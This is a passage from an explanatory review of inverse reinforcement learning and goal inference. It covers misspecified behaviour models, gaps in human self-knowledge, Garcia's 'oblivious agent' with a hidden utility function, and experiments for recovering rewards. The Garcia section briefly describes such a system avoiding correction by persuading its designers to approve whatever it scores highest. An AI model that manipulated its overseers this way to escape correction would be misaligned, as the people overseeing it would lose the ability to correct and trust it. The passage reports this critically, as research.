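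Peysakhovich counts only the deliberate reward function as the dieter's true preferences, which is a normative assumption. Someone who counted enjoying a doughnut as part of what the dieter wanted would find the standard method's answer less mistaken. The experiment was a simulation with known reward functions, so it shows that this kind of harm is possible but not how often real assistants would cause it.

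### How wrong the model can be

Skalse and Abate work out exactly how far an agent's behaviour can depart from the assumed model before the inferred reward is wrong. They analyse the same three models as in their results on ambiguity. A model is robust to a departure if every reward function the observer could infer is still equivalent to the true one. They judge equivalence by two standards, whether the reward functions have the same best policies and whether they rank all policies in the same order.

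| Assumed model | Departures that leave the best policies right | Departures that leave the full ranking right |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | None | None |
| Boltzmann-rational | Any, if the agent sometimes takes every action and takes the best ones most often | A wrong noise level |
| Reward plus a bonus for randomness | Some, but with no simple description | A wrong noise level |

An observer who uses the Boltzmann-rational model assumes that the most frequent action in each state is the best one. If this is true and only the best policies matter, the model tolerates many errors, because the exact frequencies are irrelevant. The assumption holds when the agent slips only occasionally, but it fails for the biases in the two simulations. The woman with the paper keeps waiting when she should write, and the dieter usually eats a doughnut that is right in front of her.

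None of the three models tolerates any error in the discount factor. Suppose an animal always eats, and an observer who assumes a discount factor of 0.89 infers that it gets 9 from each meal and −10 from each step alone. Eating then beats resting by 9 − 0.89 × 10 = 0.1, which fits the behaviour. If the real discount factor is 0.91, the same rewards give 9 − 0.91 × 10 = −0.1, so a robot that used them would never eat.

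Skalse and Abate prove that even a tiny error in the discount factor can put the inferred reward function at least 0.5 away from the true one, on their scale from 0 to 1. At that distance, the two functions are nearly unrelated. The proof assumes that the observer doesn't rule out explanations in which two large rewards almost cancel out, though a sensible observer might.

They prove the same for errors about the rules of the environment. An agent plans with the rules it believes in, so when those beliefs are false, an observer who assumes it plans with the real rules can misread its goal, as with the animal that ate to attract company.

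Small errors in the observed behaviour can also cause large errors in the inferred reward, if behaviour changes smoothly with reward. The proof relies on agents that are almost indifferent. With λ = 1, an animal that gains 0.01 by eating instead of resting eats 50.25 per cent of the time, while one that loses 0.01 eats 49.75 per cent of the time. A slight miscount could make one look like the other. Skalse and Abate consider such weak preferences unlikely and suggest excluding them from the analysis.

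These results describe what an observer can guarantee in the worst case with unlimited data, and typical errors may be smaller. Skalse and Abate cite experiments by Chan and colleagues (2021) in which wrong models of behaviour could cause large errors in the inferred reward, but better models reduced those errors. Shah and colleagues (2019) tried to learn people's biases from data instead of specifying them by hand, and ran into significant practical difficulties. Skalse and Abate recommend checking inferred reward functions carefully, and suggest combining behaviour with other sources of information.

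## Goals an agent does not know it has

When several reward functions fit an agent's behaviour, the obvious next step is to ask the agent which one is right. A commuter who says she takes the coast road for the view has probably told us something true. But an agent may not know its own goal, and people who claim this can mean any of four things:

- Evolution or an engineer shaped the agent for a purpose, but nothing inside the agent represents that purpose.
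- Something inside the agent represents the goal, but the agent cannot report it.
- The agent infers its goal from its own conduct, much as an outsider would, and may get it wrong.
- A designer has hidden the goal from the agent on purpose.

Each of these calls for a different kind of investigation. For example, taking a machine apart will not reveal a purpose that exists only in an engineer's notes.

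### Hunger and reproduction

Biologists have two kinds of explanation for why an animal eats, and both can be true at once. A *proximate explanation* describes the mechanism that produces the behaviour now. When the stomach is empty, hormones act on the brain, and the animal looks for food. An *ultimate explanation* gives the evolutionary reason the animal has this mechanism. Ancestors that got hungry when they needed energy left more offspring than those that did not.

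A hungry mouse can eat without having any idea of offspring. A mechanism can even operate when the benefit it evolved for is almost absent, as diet drinks show. People's taste responds to sweetness, which probably became attractive because sweet foods usually contain energy, and many people enjoy a sweet drink even when they know it contains almost none.

Hamidi and Deacon (2026), in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, describe the terminal goal of a living thing as surviving long enough to reproduce. They treat finding food and keeping a steady temperature as instrumental goals. This is a good account of why the drives exist, but it uses "terminal goal" differently from how we have used it so far. The mouse seeks food and warmth for their own sake, and it need not take descendants into account when it makes decisions. Hamidi and Deacon also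 deny that reproduction is a quantity that anything maximises. Organisms only have to do well enough to survive and reproduce, and there is no common scale for ranking different organisms, such as grass and grasshoppers.

According to one family of theories, an animal finds things rewarding when they help keep its body within safe limits, such as a range of temperatures. These theories rely on evolution to explain the limits, so an observer who wants to know why a mouse prefers one temperature to another will have to study its ancestry as well as its brain.

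A drive may not have the form of a reward function. Suppose an animal meets a predator on 10 per cent of the days when it forages, and tolerates an average risk of 5 per cent a day. It gets the most food within this limit by going out half the time. An agent that maximises expected reward has no such reason to go out only on some days, because if going out is worth more than staying in, it should go out every day. To fit the animal's behaviour, an observer would have to give both options the same value. For instance, a reward of 1 for a day's food and −10 for meeting a predator makes going out worth 1 − 0.1 × 10 = 0, the same as staying in. The animal wants as much food as its limit on risk allows, but the fitted function implies that it doesn't care whether it goes out.

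Similarly, the tree swallows that defended a spare nest box may not have been trying to stop rivals from breeding, even if evolution favoured large territories for that reason.

### What people can report about their choices

A goal that the agent represents but cannot report would be easier to investigate, because it would affect what the agent does next. For decades, psychologists have studied how the reasons people report differ from their actual reasons, but mostly for small choices rather than major life goals.

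Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued in *Telling More Than We Can Know* that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgements and choices. When people are asked why they did something, they may instead apply a general theory of what causes such behaviour. Their explanation is right when the real cause is noticeable and plausible, and wrong when it is neither.

Their best-known evidence comes from shoppers who judged clothing laid out in a row. The shoppers chose the item on the far right about four times as often as the one on the far left. The researchers randomised the order, so the quality of the clothes could not explain this. According to lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare, nobody mentioned the item's position, and when asked directly, virtually everyone denied that it had mattered.

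The shoppers were unaware of a bias, which is different from being unaware of a goal, since none of them was aiming to choose the item on the right. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) makes a related objection, that Nisbett and Wilson's readers have confused the causes of a decision process with the process itself. A shopper might accurately report that she chose a fabric because it seemed softer, without knowing that its position had made it seem softer.

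Another experiment that Nisbett and Wilson discuss comes closer to showing a hidden motive. Zimbardo and colleagues gave people painful electric shocks during a learning task and then asked them to do it again. They told some people that the research was very important and told others only that the experimenter was curious. Those given the weaker reason learned better the second time, and their skin reacted less to the shocks, as if they had convinced themselves that the shocks were mild. But their pain ratings were not significantly lower than the other group's.

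Nisbett and Wilson found that in most studies of this kind, behaviour or bodily reactions changed but what people said did not change significantly. They also asked the investigators how closely each person's report matched their behaviour. Only three could still supply the correlations, which were all close to zero. This is a small sample, but the results fit the idea that a state can guide a person's behaviour without appearing in their report.

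*Testing the construct validity of competing measurement approaches to probed mind-wandering reports* points out that Nisbett and Wilson accepted some self-knowledge. They held that people know what they are attending to and feeling, and know more than observers about their "emotions, evaluations, and plans". This concession matters here because a goal is often part of a plan. A farmer who plans to sell his cabbages knows that this is why he is ploughing, but he may be less reliable about why he wants the money.

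### Swapped photographs

In *How Something Can Be Said About Telling More Than We Can Know* (2006), Johansson, Hall and colleagues complained that no experimental research programme had continued Nisbett and Wilson's work. Their own method, first reported in 2005, tests whether people notice when someone changes the result of their choice.

Participants in a 2005 experiment saw 15 pairs of photographs of women and picked the more attractive face in each pair. They then explained their choice while holding the photograph, but in three trials the experimenter had used a card trick to hand them the rejected one. *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children* reports that participants missed 87 per cent of the swaps at the time, and that 70 per cent remained undetected after the experiment. Some people justified their choice with features that only the rejected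 face had. Researchers call this *choice blindness*, and *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur* lists replications with consumer goods, moral decisions and reports of symptoms.

The usual interpretation assumes that people who don't mention a swap didn't notice it. Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*. Their 41 participants chose between colour photographs on a computer, which swapped the chosen picture in 8 of 30 trials. Participants mentioned 56 per cent of the swaps at the time. Afterwards, the researchers explained the trick and asked participants to pick out the swapped pairs. Participants correctly identified 83 per cent of the swaps they had not mentioned, and wrongly picked about 3 per cent of the ordinary trials.

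Nine of the ten people who had never mentioned a swap said they had thought the swaps were part of the experiment. Others had assumed they had pressed the wrong key. Participants' pupils also widened more after swaps than after ordinary trials, even after swaps they did not mention at the time.

Faces gave a less clear result. In a second experiment with 23 people and black-and-white photographs of women, participants later identified only 29 per cent of the swaps they had not mentioned. But they also failed to pick out nearly half of the swaps that they *had* mentioned, so poor memory must explain part of the difference. We can make a rough correction. Participants picked 53 per cent of the swaps they had mentioned and wrongly picked 9 per cent of ordinary trials. If they remembered unmentioned swaps equally well whenever they had noticed them, and guessed at the 9 per cent rate when they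 had not, they must have noticed a share x of the unmentioned swaps, where

0.53x + 0.09(1 − x) = 0.29

This gives an x of about 0.45. On these assumptions, people noticed a little under half of the swaps they did not mention.

Grassi and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not fully apply to experiments with card tricks, where people may doubt their memory or hesitate to accuse the experimenter. Their study still makes choice blindness weaker evidence that people don't know what they want, but it does not make people's explanations more trustworthy. Eight of the ten people who never mentioned a swap said they had given reasons for choosing the picture in front of them, which they had not chosen. An observer who relied on those reasons would be misled whether or not the speakers knew about the swap.

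### Renters who know what they value

*Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) provides more direct evidence. Participants made 100 choices between homes to rent, each described by nine attributes such as size and nearby traffic, and then reported how much weight they had given each attribute. The researchers compared these reports with the actual weights, which they estimated from the choices much as an inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) method estimates a reward function made up of weighted features.

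The average correlation between reported and estimated weights was 0.80 in one study of homes and 0.86 in another, where 1 would be a perfect match. In a study of films it was 0.57. Decision scientists who read a description of the studies of homes had predicted only 0.44. Many participants used a single attribute, which is easy to report, but the correlations were almost as high when those participants were excluded.

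If people worked out their weights from general theories or from watching their own choices, an outsider with the same information should estimate those weights equally well. Morris and colleagues therefore showed each participant's choices to another person and paid that person for accuracy. The observers' average correlations were lower than the participants' own by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films. This suggests that the participants had some private knowledge, although *Invisible Gorillas in the Mind* warns that inference is hard to rule out completely.

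Self-knowledge also varied from nearly perfect to worse than chance. Only 35 to 47 per cent of participants correctly identified the overall method they had used to combine the attributes, compared with about 17 per cent expected from guessing. The conditions favoured accurate reports, since the researchers listed the attributes and told participants at the start to pay attention to how they chose.

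For our purposes, the main limitation is that the weights describe a reward function, not the goal behind it. A renter may know that she cares most about size, but Morris and colleagues did not test whether she knows why. She might want room for guests or more distance from her family.

### Reading one's own behaviour

According to the psychologist Daryl Bem's *self-perception theory*, people learn about their own attitudes partly by observing their behaviour and its circumstances. They rely on this most when their feelings are weak or unclear. The commuter may notice that she keeps taking the coast road although nobody makes her, and conclude that she must love the sea.

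Nisbett and Wilson describe an experiment by Bem and McConnell in which people wrote essays against their own opinions. In such experiments, people who believe they chose freely to write the essay usually move towards its position, while those forced or paid heavily to write it do not. Bem and McConnell asked participants what they had thought a week earlier. Those whose opinions had changed said they had held the new opinion all along, while a control group remembered their earlier views accurately.

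This fits Bem's theory. People who wrote something without being made to would infer that they probably believe it, and that they probably believed it last week too. The main rival theory, cognitive dissonance, holds that people change their minds to relieve the discomfort of having acted without a good reason. The experiment doesn't decide between the two, because people might also relieve a discomfort without noticing.

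Valins and Ray showed slides to people who feared snakes while playing sounds that they took for their own heartbeat. The beat sped up before electric shocks but stayed steady when they saw snakes. They then went closer to a live boa constrictor than people who knew that the sounds meant nothing, but when asked, they did not say they were less afraid. If they had inferred from the sounds that they were braver than they thought, the inference changed their behaviour but not their reports of fear.

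Benson-Tilsen, in *Do humans derive values from fictitious imputed coherence?*, goes further than Bem by suggesting that people ask what a purposeful agent would have been trying to achieve by behaving as they have, and then adopt the answer as a goal. In effect, they apply IRL to themselves and pursue the reward function they infer. The inferred goal becomes a real one once the person acts on it, even if it did not drive their earlier behaviour.

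Suppose the animal that eats only to be alone forgets it ever had a rival. It sees itself eating every day, decides that it must like food, and begins to get a reward of 0.2 from each meal. It now keeps eating behind the fence, where it would once have stopped, because the 0.2 reward is greater than the 0.1 penalty for the effort of each meal. An experimenter who ran the fence test then would correctly conclude that the animal values food, but would be wrong about why it originally ate.

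Benson-Tilsen offers several possible human examples. People who agree to put up a small sign for a cause are more likely to agree later to a large, ugly one, perhaps because they have concluded that the cause matters to them. Someone who has spent years earning money for other purposes might start to want money for its own sake. He would first have wrongly concluded that he valued money itself, much as an assistant might wrongly conclude that Alice loves vegetables, and that belief would then have led him to value it.

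He admits that the idea has weaknesses. Doing one good deed sometimes makes people feel free to do less afterwards, which is the opposite of what the sign example suggests. His account of fear is also imprecise. Babies pay special attention to snakes, and he suggests that people might later take this attention as a sign that snakes are dangerous. But babies also pay special attention to faces, and most people do not conclude that faces are dangerous. A person who interprets her own past behaviour faces the same ambiguity as any other observer, and needs some rule for choosing among the goals that fit it.

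One possible test is to see what people do in private. Someone who only wants to appear to hold a value has less reason to act on it when nobody is watching, whereas someone who has adopted it should continue. There is also some evidence that choices change preferences. *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* cites studies in which people liked an option more after choosing it and the rejected one less, as well as work that disputes this.

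### An agent designed not to know

Garcia proposes an AI system, called an *oblivious agent*, whose designers hide part of its utility function and penalise it for learning about that part. The agent cannot inspect or change the hidden part. It also forgets the score of the option it chooses, and it cannot deliberately delete anything else from its memory.

Without the forgetting, the system could not act, because every choice would teach it something about the formula. The ban on deleting stops it from learning the formula, using it and then deleting the knowledge to escape the penalty. The system could still try to infer its hidden goal from the record of its past actions, as Benson-Tilsen thinks people do. Garcia answers that it would choose not to, because it could never remove the penalty.

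This requires the system to recognise in advance which thoughts would reveal the goal. It also requires a way to measure how much the system already knows about the goal. Garcia represents this knowledge by a number but does not explain how to calculate it. Without a reliable measure, the designers could not apply the penalty.

The hidden function also has more influence than Garcia suggests. According to Garcia, the system's model of what people want, together with its reasoning power, completely determines its behaviour. But suppose the designers would approve equally of two actions, which the hidden function scores 2 and 3. The system expects no correction for either, so it picks the one that scores 3. Over many such choices, a pattern could reveal the hidden function to an observer, or to the system itself if it reviewed them.

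Garcia also warns that the system might do best by changing what its designers want. It could avoid correction by persuading them to approve of whatever scored highest. Garcia adds that it is unclear whether anyone could build the three constraints into a large language model.

The proposal therefore does not establish that ignorance would make an AI system safe, but it does describe a clear case of an agent having a goal without knowing it. The formula is in the system's code and affects its choices, and an engineer could read it even though the system cannot. The system knows the other half of its purpose, which is to avoid learning the formula.

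### The robot that shoots at blue things

All this assumes that there is a goal to find. Scott Alexander's *The Blue-Minimizing Robot* (2011) describes a robot that may not have one. It moves forward, scans the scene with a camera, and fires a laser wherever the image is blue enough. An observer would naturally say its goal is to rid the world of blue objects.

Alexander then imagines the robot in a room where a grey projector produces a blue hologram. The robot fires at the hologram, with no effect, and ignores the projector. If someone puts a lens over the camera that makes yellow look blue, the robot shoots at yellow things and doesn't try to remove the lens. An observer could save the theory by saying that the robot wants to destroy whatever looks blue to its present camera, except for holograms. Alexander compares this to bending a curve to fit every point in the data. He thinks the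 robot has no goal and just carries out its program.

The robot's makers may well have had a goal, such as attacking enemies in blue uniforms. They wrote a program that would serve this goal in the conditions they expected, but did not put the goal itself into the program. As with the mouse, the purpose explains why the mechanism exists but is not part of it.

Alexander also imagines the robot with a humanlike mind attached, which can watch what the robot does but cannot read or change its program. This mind might decide that its quest was to destroy everything blue, and feel ashamed when the lens made it shoot yellow things instead. It might search for a hidden motive for shooting them, but it would never find one, because its only evidence of a quest was its own guess about its behaviour.

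### Goals in the eye of the observer

The philosopher Daniel Dennett used the term *intentional stance* for explaining what something does by attributing beliefs and goals to it and assuming it acts sensibly on them. The alternative is the *physical stance*, in which we predict what it will do from its parts and the laws of nature. Most people predict a chess program's moves by assuming it wants to win, because tracing its circuits would take far too long. The assumption can work whether or not the program contains anything we would call a wish.

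*Formalising the intentional stance 1*, by McGregor and his co-authors, gives a mathematical version of this idea. An observer may attribute a goal together with beliefs about the world to a system if, in a world that matched those beliefs, the system's behaviour would give it the best possible chance of reaching the goal at least once.

They prove that every system has at least one such interpretation. If its behaviour contains no randomness, there is a combination for which that behaviour is the single best choice. One way to construct it is to suppose the system believes any other action would make success impossible. The blue-shooting robot, for instance, might believe that it must fire at blue things or fail for ever. They doubt that such an explanation would often be useful, but nothing in the behaviour rules it out.

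They also show that the same sensible behaviour can fit very different beliefs. Suppose a system has a 90 per cent chance of succeeding at its first attempt and cannot tell whether it did. If it succeeded, action A would bring a second success. If it failed, only action B would bring a first. The system wants to succeed at least once, so it chooses B, which raises its chance to 100 per cent, while A would leave it at 90. An observer could say that the system believes it failed, or that it believes it probably succeeded and is preparing for the possibility that it failed.

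McGregor and his co-authors regard having several interpretations as a strength, because taking the intentional stance is the observer's choice. But they accept that their framework does not yet provide a way to judge which interpretation is better, even though Dennett thought the stance was much more productive for some systems than for others. The framework also does not describe the form in which a system represents its goal. An animal that aims to fill its stomach and one that aims to leave no food on the ground might act alike for a long time, and the framework could not describe the difference in how they think. McGregor and his co-authors suggest that patterns of delays and mistakes could be relevant here.

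### Wants that people have not settled yet

Armstrong doubts that people know their own reward functions, as cooperative inverse reinforcement learning assumes they do. He thinks people have partial pictures of what they want, each reliable only in familiar situations, and that somebody would have to construct any complete reward function from these pictures.

Suppose an AI assistant asks a man what he really wants. He says money, and when it asks whether he is sure, he says yes. If the assistant assumes he knows his reward function, it will try to make him as rich as possible. But if it assumes his answer is a simplification, it will ask whether he would still want the money if he could buy nothing with it and everyone despised him. He would probably say no. The question separates money from the things that normally come with it.

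The man may have had the goal before he was asked, or he may have made it up to answer the question. If he would give the same answer next week, and to a friend as well as to the assistant, it is reasonable to say that he never wanted money alone. But he may never have considered some questions, such as whether he would give up half his memories to live twice as long. If his answer to one of these depends on his mood or on who is asking, he may have no settled preference to discover. He could still have definite preferences about other things.

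### When there is something to discover

Two systems can behave identically even though only one has a goal inside. In the comments on *The Blue-Minimizing Robot*, Wei Dai describes a second robot that acts just like the first. It represents the world as a grid of coloured cells, predicts that any blue cell it shoots will change colour, and prefers grids with less blue. An engineer who opened up both robots would find predictions and a score in the second, but only a colour threshold in the first. An observer can therefore choose between "it wants less blue" and "it fires when it sees blue" by examining the robot's internals, rather than by taste.

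Inspecting an agent's program does not settle every question about its goal. Dai asks what his robot really wants, given that the world is not a grid of coloured cells. Other commenters disagreed about whether it would be just as satisfied to alter its own camera so that it saw less blue. The program alone may not determine how to apply the robot's goal to a world the robot cannot represent. Much the same difficulty arises with a person who has never considered a question.

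New information can also distinguish between explanations that fit the old behaviour. Alexander's robot keeps firing at the hologram even when it learns how a projector works. A system that aimed to reduce the amount of blue, and could use what it learned, would attack the projector instead. Another commenter proposes a general test, in which an outcome is a better candidate for a goal the more the action's effect on it explains why the agent acts.

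By this test, reproduction is not the mouse's hidden goal. A sterilised mouse still eats when it is hungry, although eating can no longer lead to offspring. The link between food and offspring explains why the mouse's ancestors passed on hunger, but not why this mouse is eating now.

A person who infers a goal from her own behaviour may infer one she did not have at the time. She may have first taken the coast road only because of roadworks on the motorway, and she may not have loved the sea then. If she later decides that she loves the sea and starts to choose the road for that reason, she has a real goal from that point on. An observer has to ask when she began to act on it, because her account of the early trips may be wrong even if her account of today's trip is right.

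What people say about their goals after careful thought is good evidence of those goals only if whatever produces the answer also influences their behaviour. One commenter on Alexander's essay argues that people, unlike the robot, have a part of the mind that can consider what they want, and that we can ask it. Another replies by imagining a robot that gives thoughtful answers about its values and then goes straight back to shooting at blue things. The same condition applies to language models' reports about themselves.

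A goal that an agent represents but cannot report can pass all of these tests. Suppose the commuter sincerely says that she goes to the office for the salary, but she also unconsciously keeps track of whether a particular colleague will be there. She stays at home on the days when he is away, and applies for a transfer when he moves, even though it means less pay. Her report is wrong, and her behaviour changes with the outcome she does not mention. Research on human self-report makes such cases plausible but doesn't show how common they are. Nisbett and Wilson's evidence mostly concerns unnoticed influences, and Morris and colleagues found that many people know what they value. Garcia's hidden function is a simpler example, because an engineer can read it directly instead of inferring it from behaviour.

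## What further observation and experiment can reveal

An observer can learn more about the commuter's motives on the day her colleague moves to another branch than from years of watching her usual commute. An experimenter can arrange such changes instead of waiting for them, as in the fence test. Theorists have worked out how many changes, and what kind, are needed to recover the reward function of an agent that plans well.

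### Choosing the environment

Amin and Singh separated the ambiguity that experiments can remove from the ambiguity that they cannot, and described how to remove the first kind. Their observer can freely choose where each action leads from each state. The agent always takes the best action, and its reward depends only on the state it arrives in.

The observer first looks for the agent's favourite state. The observer pairs the states and lets the agent either stay in one state or switch to the other in its pair. The agent's choice shows which state it likes at least as much as the other. One environment can hold all the pairs, so each round removes half the candidates. The observer finds the agent's least favourite state in the same way.

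For every other state s, the agent then chooses between staying there for good and taking a gamble. The gamble leads permanently to the worst state with probability α, and otherwise permanently to the best. The observer adjusts α, halving the remaining range each time, to find the point at which the agent would be indifferent. At that point,

R(s) = α R_min + (1 − α) R_max

where R_min and R_max are the rewards of the worst and best states.

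Suppose an animal values a meal at 0.2 and being alone at 1. Resting with the rival is then worth 0, eating with the rival 0.2, resting alone 1 and eating alone 1.2. The animal is indifferent between always eating with the rival and a gamble that gives it a 0.2/1.2 = 1/6 chance of always eating alone and otherwise leaves it always resting with the rival. For the animal to be indifferent between the gamble and always resting alone, the chance has to be 1/1.2 = 5/6. The observer can conclude from these two chances that the animal values being alone five times as much as a meal. The observer does not need to know the discount factor, because both options last for ever.

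With 100 states, it takes seven rounds to find the best state, seven to find the worst, and seven more to place all the others to within 0.01 on a scale from worst to best. Each round uses one environment, so the total is 21 environments. With 1,000 states, the total rises only to 27.

Amin and Singh consider such a powerful observer unrealistic, and they also studied one who must choose from a fixed set of environments, such as mazes with movable walls. Their method picks the maze that is guaranteed to rule out the most reward functions, whatever the agent does in it. In the 10 × 10 grids, where the best square was worth 10, a single maze left an error of more than 5. Their method reduced the error to 0.27 after 25 mazes. The better of two methods that picked mazes at random still had an error of 0.97 after 25 mazes, a level their method reached after 16.

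Moving walls helps because it changes the distances to the rewards. Suppose an agent walks four steps to square y and stays there, when it could have walked eleven steps to square x. With a discount factor of 0.8, y must be worth at least 0.8⁷, or about 21 per cent, of what x is worth.

This method can only distinguish between explanations that can be stated in terms of the observer's list of states. If the list for the commuter contains her home, the roads and the office, but not whether her colleague is in, rearranging the roads will not show that she goes to see him.

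### One person in many tasks

An observer who cannot build mazes may still see the same person do many different things. Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017), in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, divide a person's reward into a part θ that is the same in every task and a known part R that belongs to the task:

total reward = θ + R

In the driving example, R rewards the car for parking in a space, while θ covers general principles such as courtesy. A machine given only R might park neatly but block in the neighbouring cars.

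If the machine can choose the tasks, it can measure θ, the value a person places on a state, by varying the task reward R, much as the experimenter raised the effort of eating until the animal gave up. In each state, the person can either stay or leave for a reference state worth 0, and she stays if θ + R is above 0. Suppose boxing in a neighbour is worth −0.3 to her. She leaves when R is 0, so θ must be negative. She stays when R is 0.5 and leaves when it is 0.25, so θ must lie between −0.5 and −0.25. Each demonstration covers every state at once, so if θ starts out between −1 and 1, eight demonstrations narrow it to a range of less than 0.01, however many states there are.

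Known payments also fix the units. If θ were twice as large, she would need twice the payment, so the observer can rule out changes of scale. Only an added constant remains unknown.

In a second version, the machine does not choose the tasks. It proposes a policy for each one, and the person demonstrates a better policy only if the proposal falls short by more than a tolerance ε. The machine keeps a region of possible values for θ, shaped like a stretched ball, and acts as if the centre were correct. Each demonstration rules out half of the region, and the machine then draws a smaller region around the remaining half. With d unknown rewards, Amin and colleagues prove that the number of mistakes grows no faster than d² log(d/ε), even if an adversary picks the tasks.

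This guarantee limits mistakes but does not ensure that the machine learns the person's goal. If the same task comes up every day, one demonstration is enough, and the machine learns nothing more until the task changes.

The person also has to notice when something is wrong. Amin and colleagues suggest that a policy worse than her own arguably should not count as a mistake if she does not realise it is worse. That seems reasonable for a badly parked car, but less so for a decision whose harm appears years later.

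### Two discount factors, two environments or a deadline

Cao and colleagues need far fewer observations, because their agents act partly at random and so their choices also show how strong each preference is. Observations from a single environment still leave one number undetermined for each state. They show that a second set of observations, made with a sufficiently different discount factor or environment rules, can determine all of these numbers up to a constant.

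An animal in the food world gains f + γs by eating instead of resting, where f is the value of a meal, s is the value of a step alone and γ is the discount factor. When λ, the weight on randomness, is 1, a food agent with f = 1 eats 73 per cent of the time, whatever its discount factor. A space agent with s = 1.11 also eats 73 per cent of the time when γ = 0.9, but only 61 per cent when γ = 0.4. An observer who sees the same animal under both discount factors can solve for f and s.

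To define "different enough", Cao and colleagues use the fact that the reward is the same in both settings. The two formulas for it must therefore agree:

λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γE[v(s')] = λ log π̃(a|s) + ṽ(s) − γ̃Ẽ[ṽ(s')]

The symbols with a tilde refer to the second setting. There is one equation for each action in each state, but only two unknowns per state, v(s) and ṽ(s). The observer can recover the reward up to a constant if these equations determine at least one of the two value functions up to a constant.

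The food world with and without the fence meets this condition. Two discount factors with the fence in place do not, because nothing the animal does behind the fence affects where the rival will be. A more patient animal would behave the same way, so the observer would measure f again without learning s.

Settings that only just meet the condition have little practical use. If the discount factor falls from 0.9 to 0.89, the space agent eats 72.9 per cent of the time instead of 73.1. An observer would need to record about 300,000 choices at each discount factor to detect the difference reliably.

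It may also be hard to find the kind of pair that Cao and colleagues consider, two agents with the same reward but different discount factors. An observer usually has no independent evidence that two agents are such a pair. Sometimes no single reward fits both, which shows that the assumption of a shared reward is wrong. But suppose one animal is a food agent with γ = 0.9 and the other is a space agent with γ = 0.4. They eat 73 and 61 per cent of the time, exactly as a space agent would at two levels of patience. An observer who assumed they had the same reward would conclude that neither cared about food.

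If an agent faces a deadline, an observer may not need to watch it in a second setting. An animal with one decision left gains only f by eating, because it has no later step to enjoy alone. One decision earlier, it gains f + γs. Building on work by Kim and colleagues, Cao and colleagues show that an observer can often recover the reward, up to a constant, from how the agent's behaviour changes as the deadline approaches. The reward must stay the same over time, the observer must know how much the agent values the state it ends in, and the agent's possible actions must vary enough in how long they keep it in each state.

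| What the observer can vary or use | Assumption about the agent | What remains unknown about the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Any rules of the environment | Always acts optimally | Units and an added constant |
| Any task reward | Always acts optimally | An added constant |
| Two different enough discount factors or environments | Optimal apart from a known amount of randomness | An added constant |
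| The time left before a known deadline | Optimal apart from a known amount of randomness | An added constant |

None of these results solves the problem of an unknown planner, because an agent that has the opposite goal and picks the actions that serve it worst would behave identically in every new setting. The results also assume that the agent understands each change. An animal that has just encountered the fence may keep eating because it has not yet learned that the rival cannot return.

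### Own reward and concern for others

People also act to help others or to spite them, which gives the observer another unknown. *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems* represents each agent's total reward as its own reward r plus a weighted average of the others' own rewards:

total reward = r + c × (average of the others' own rewards)

The weight c is the agent's level of altruism. An agent with c = 0 is selfish, one with c = 1 values the others' average reward as much as its own, and one with a negative c wants them to do badly.

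Suppose a cook's choices show that passing an onion to her colleague is worth 0.5 to her. She may enjoy passing onions, or she may care about the colleague, who gains 1 from having it. If r is the value she places on passing an onion for its own sake and c is the value she places on each unit a colleague gains, an observer who sees her with only this colleague can learn only that r + c = 0.5. On her next shift, she works with someone who gains only 0.2 from an onion, and passing it is worth 0.1 to her, so r + 0.2c = 0.1. Together, the two equations give c = 0.5 and r = 0, which means she passes onions entirely for her colleagues' sake.

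To find out what the onion is worth to each colleague, the observer must also see the colleagues in more than one group. According to the paper's main theorem, the observer can recover each agent's altruism exactly, and each agent's own rewards up to a constant, if and only if each agent appears in two groups that are different enough. This condition resembles the one for two environments, because a new partner changes what an agent's actions lead to. If agents work in pairs, three agents are enough, since each appears in two of the three possible pairs.

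The theorem assumes that the agents know one another's rewards and respond well to one another, apart from some randomness. It also assumes that each agent cares equally about everyone it meets, so it does not cover the commuter who goes to work to see one particular colleague.

The researchers tested their method in a simulated kitchen with three chefs, two of whom worked on each shift. Every chef was selfish or mildly hostile to the others. The method received 1,000 recordings, either all from one pair or divided among the three pairs. Using recordings of all three pairs reduced the error in the estimates of altruism from 0.076 to 0.008 and the error in the estimates of the chefs' own rewards from 0.225 to 0.016, on a scale where random guessing scores 1.

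The researchers then replaced a chef with an AI partner that used the inferred rewards, and varied how much weight it gave to the remaining chef's rewards. When the rewards were inferred from all three pairs, the remaining chef did almost as well as with a partner that used the true rewards. When a rival method inferred the rewards from one pair, making the partner more altruistic did not help the chef and sometimes did harm.

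In practice, one group can still be quite informative. In randomly generated three-player games, a method that assumed the players were in equilibrium estimated altruism with an error of 0.059 from one group and 0.040 from four. The theorem gives the conditions under which the data alone determine the answer, whereas this method also started with assumptions about which rewards were likely. The method was less reliable in four-player games.

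### A reward good enough for planning patrols

Some observers need to know only how an agent will respond to a new policy, not its exact reward function. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi, 2026) uses the example of rangers who protect wildlife from poachers. The rangers are the leader and commit to a policy, such as how often to patrol each area. The poachers are the follower and respond to it. The researchers judge an inferred reward by how much worse the leader does by relying on it than by using the best policy for the follower's true reward.

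Watching the poachers respond to the same patrols may not show whether patrols deter them. Suppose two areas have equally valuable animals, and the rangers spend half their time in each. The poachers will also divide their time equally, whether they fear the patrols or not, so another year of records will not help. If the rangers instead spend a week entirely in the north, poachers who do not fear patrols will still go there half the time, but those for whom a full patrol lowers an area's value by 2 will go there only 12 per cent of the time (with λ = 1).

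Bergerault and colleagues prove that in some games, no method based on observing the responses to a single policy can guarantee, with a probability above one half, that the leader's loss will be below a certain fixed amount, however much data the observer collects.

Their own method therefore varies the leader's policy. After each response, it updates its estimate of the follower's reward, then picks the policy whose response should most reduce the remaining uncertainty. Four times as many observations halve the bound on the leader's loss, and the researchers prove that no method can improve on this rate in general, apart from logarithmic factors. The guarantee applies only after a warm-up period, which can be very long if the follower is highly consistent. For example, a poacher who almost never goes to the second-best area provides little evidence of how much worse it is. In practice, the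 method can run with a shorter warm-up or none.

In a simulated anti-poaching task, the method did about as well as the alternatives or better, even though some of them learned from examples of equilibrium play. The simulation does not include the downside of experimenting, which for real rangers could mean leaving the south unguarded for a week.

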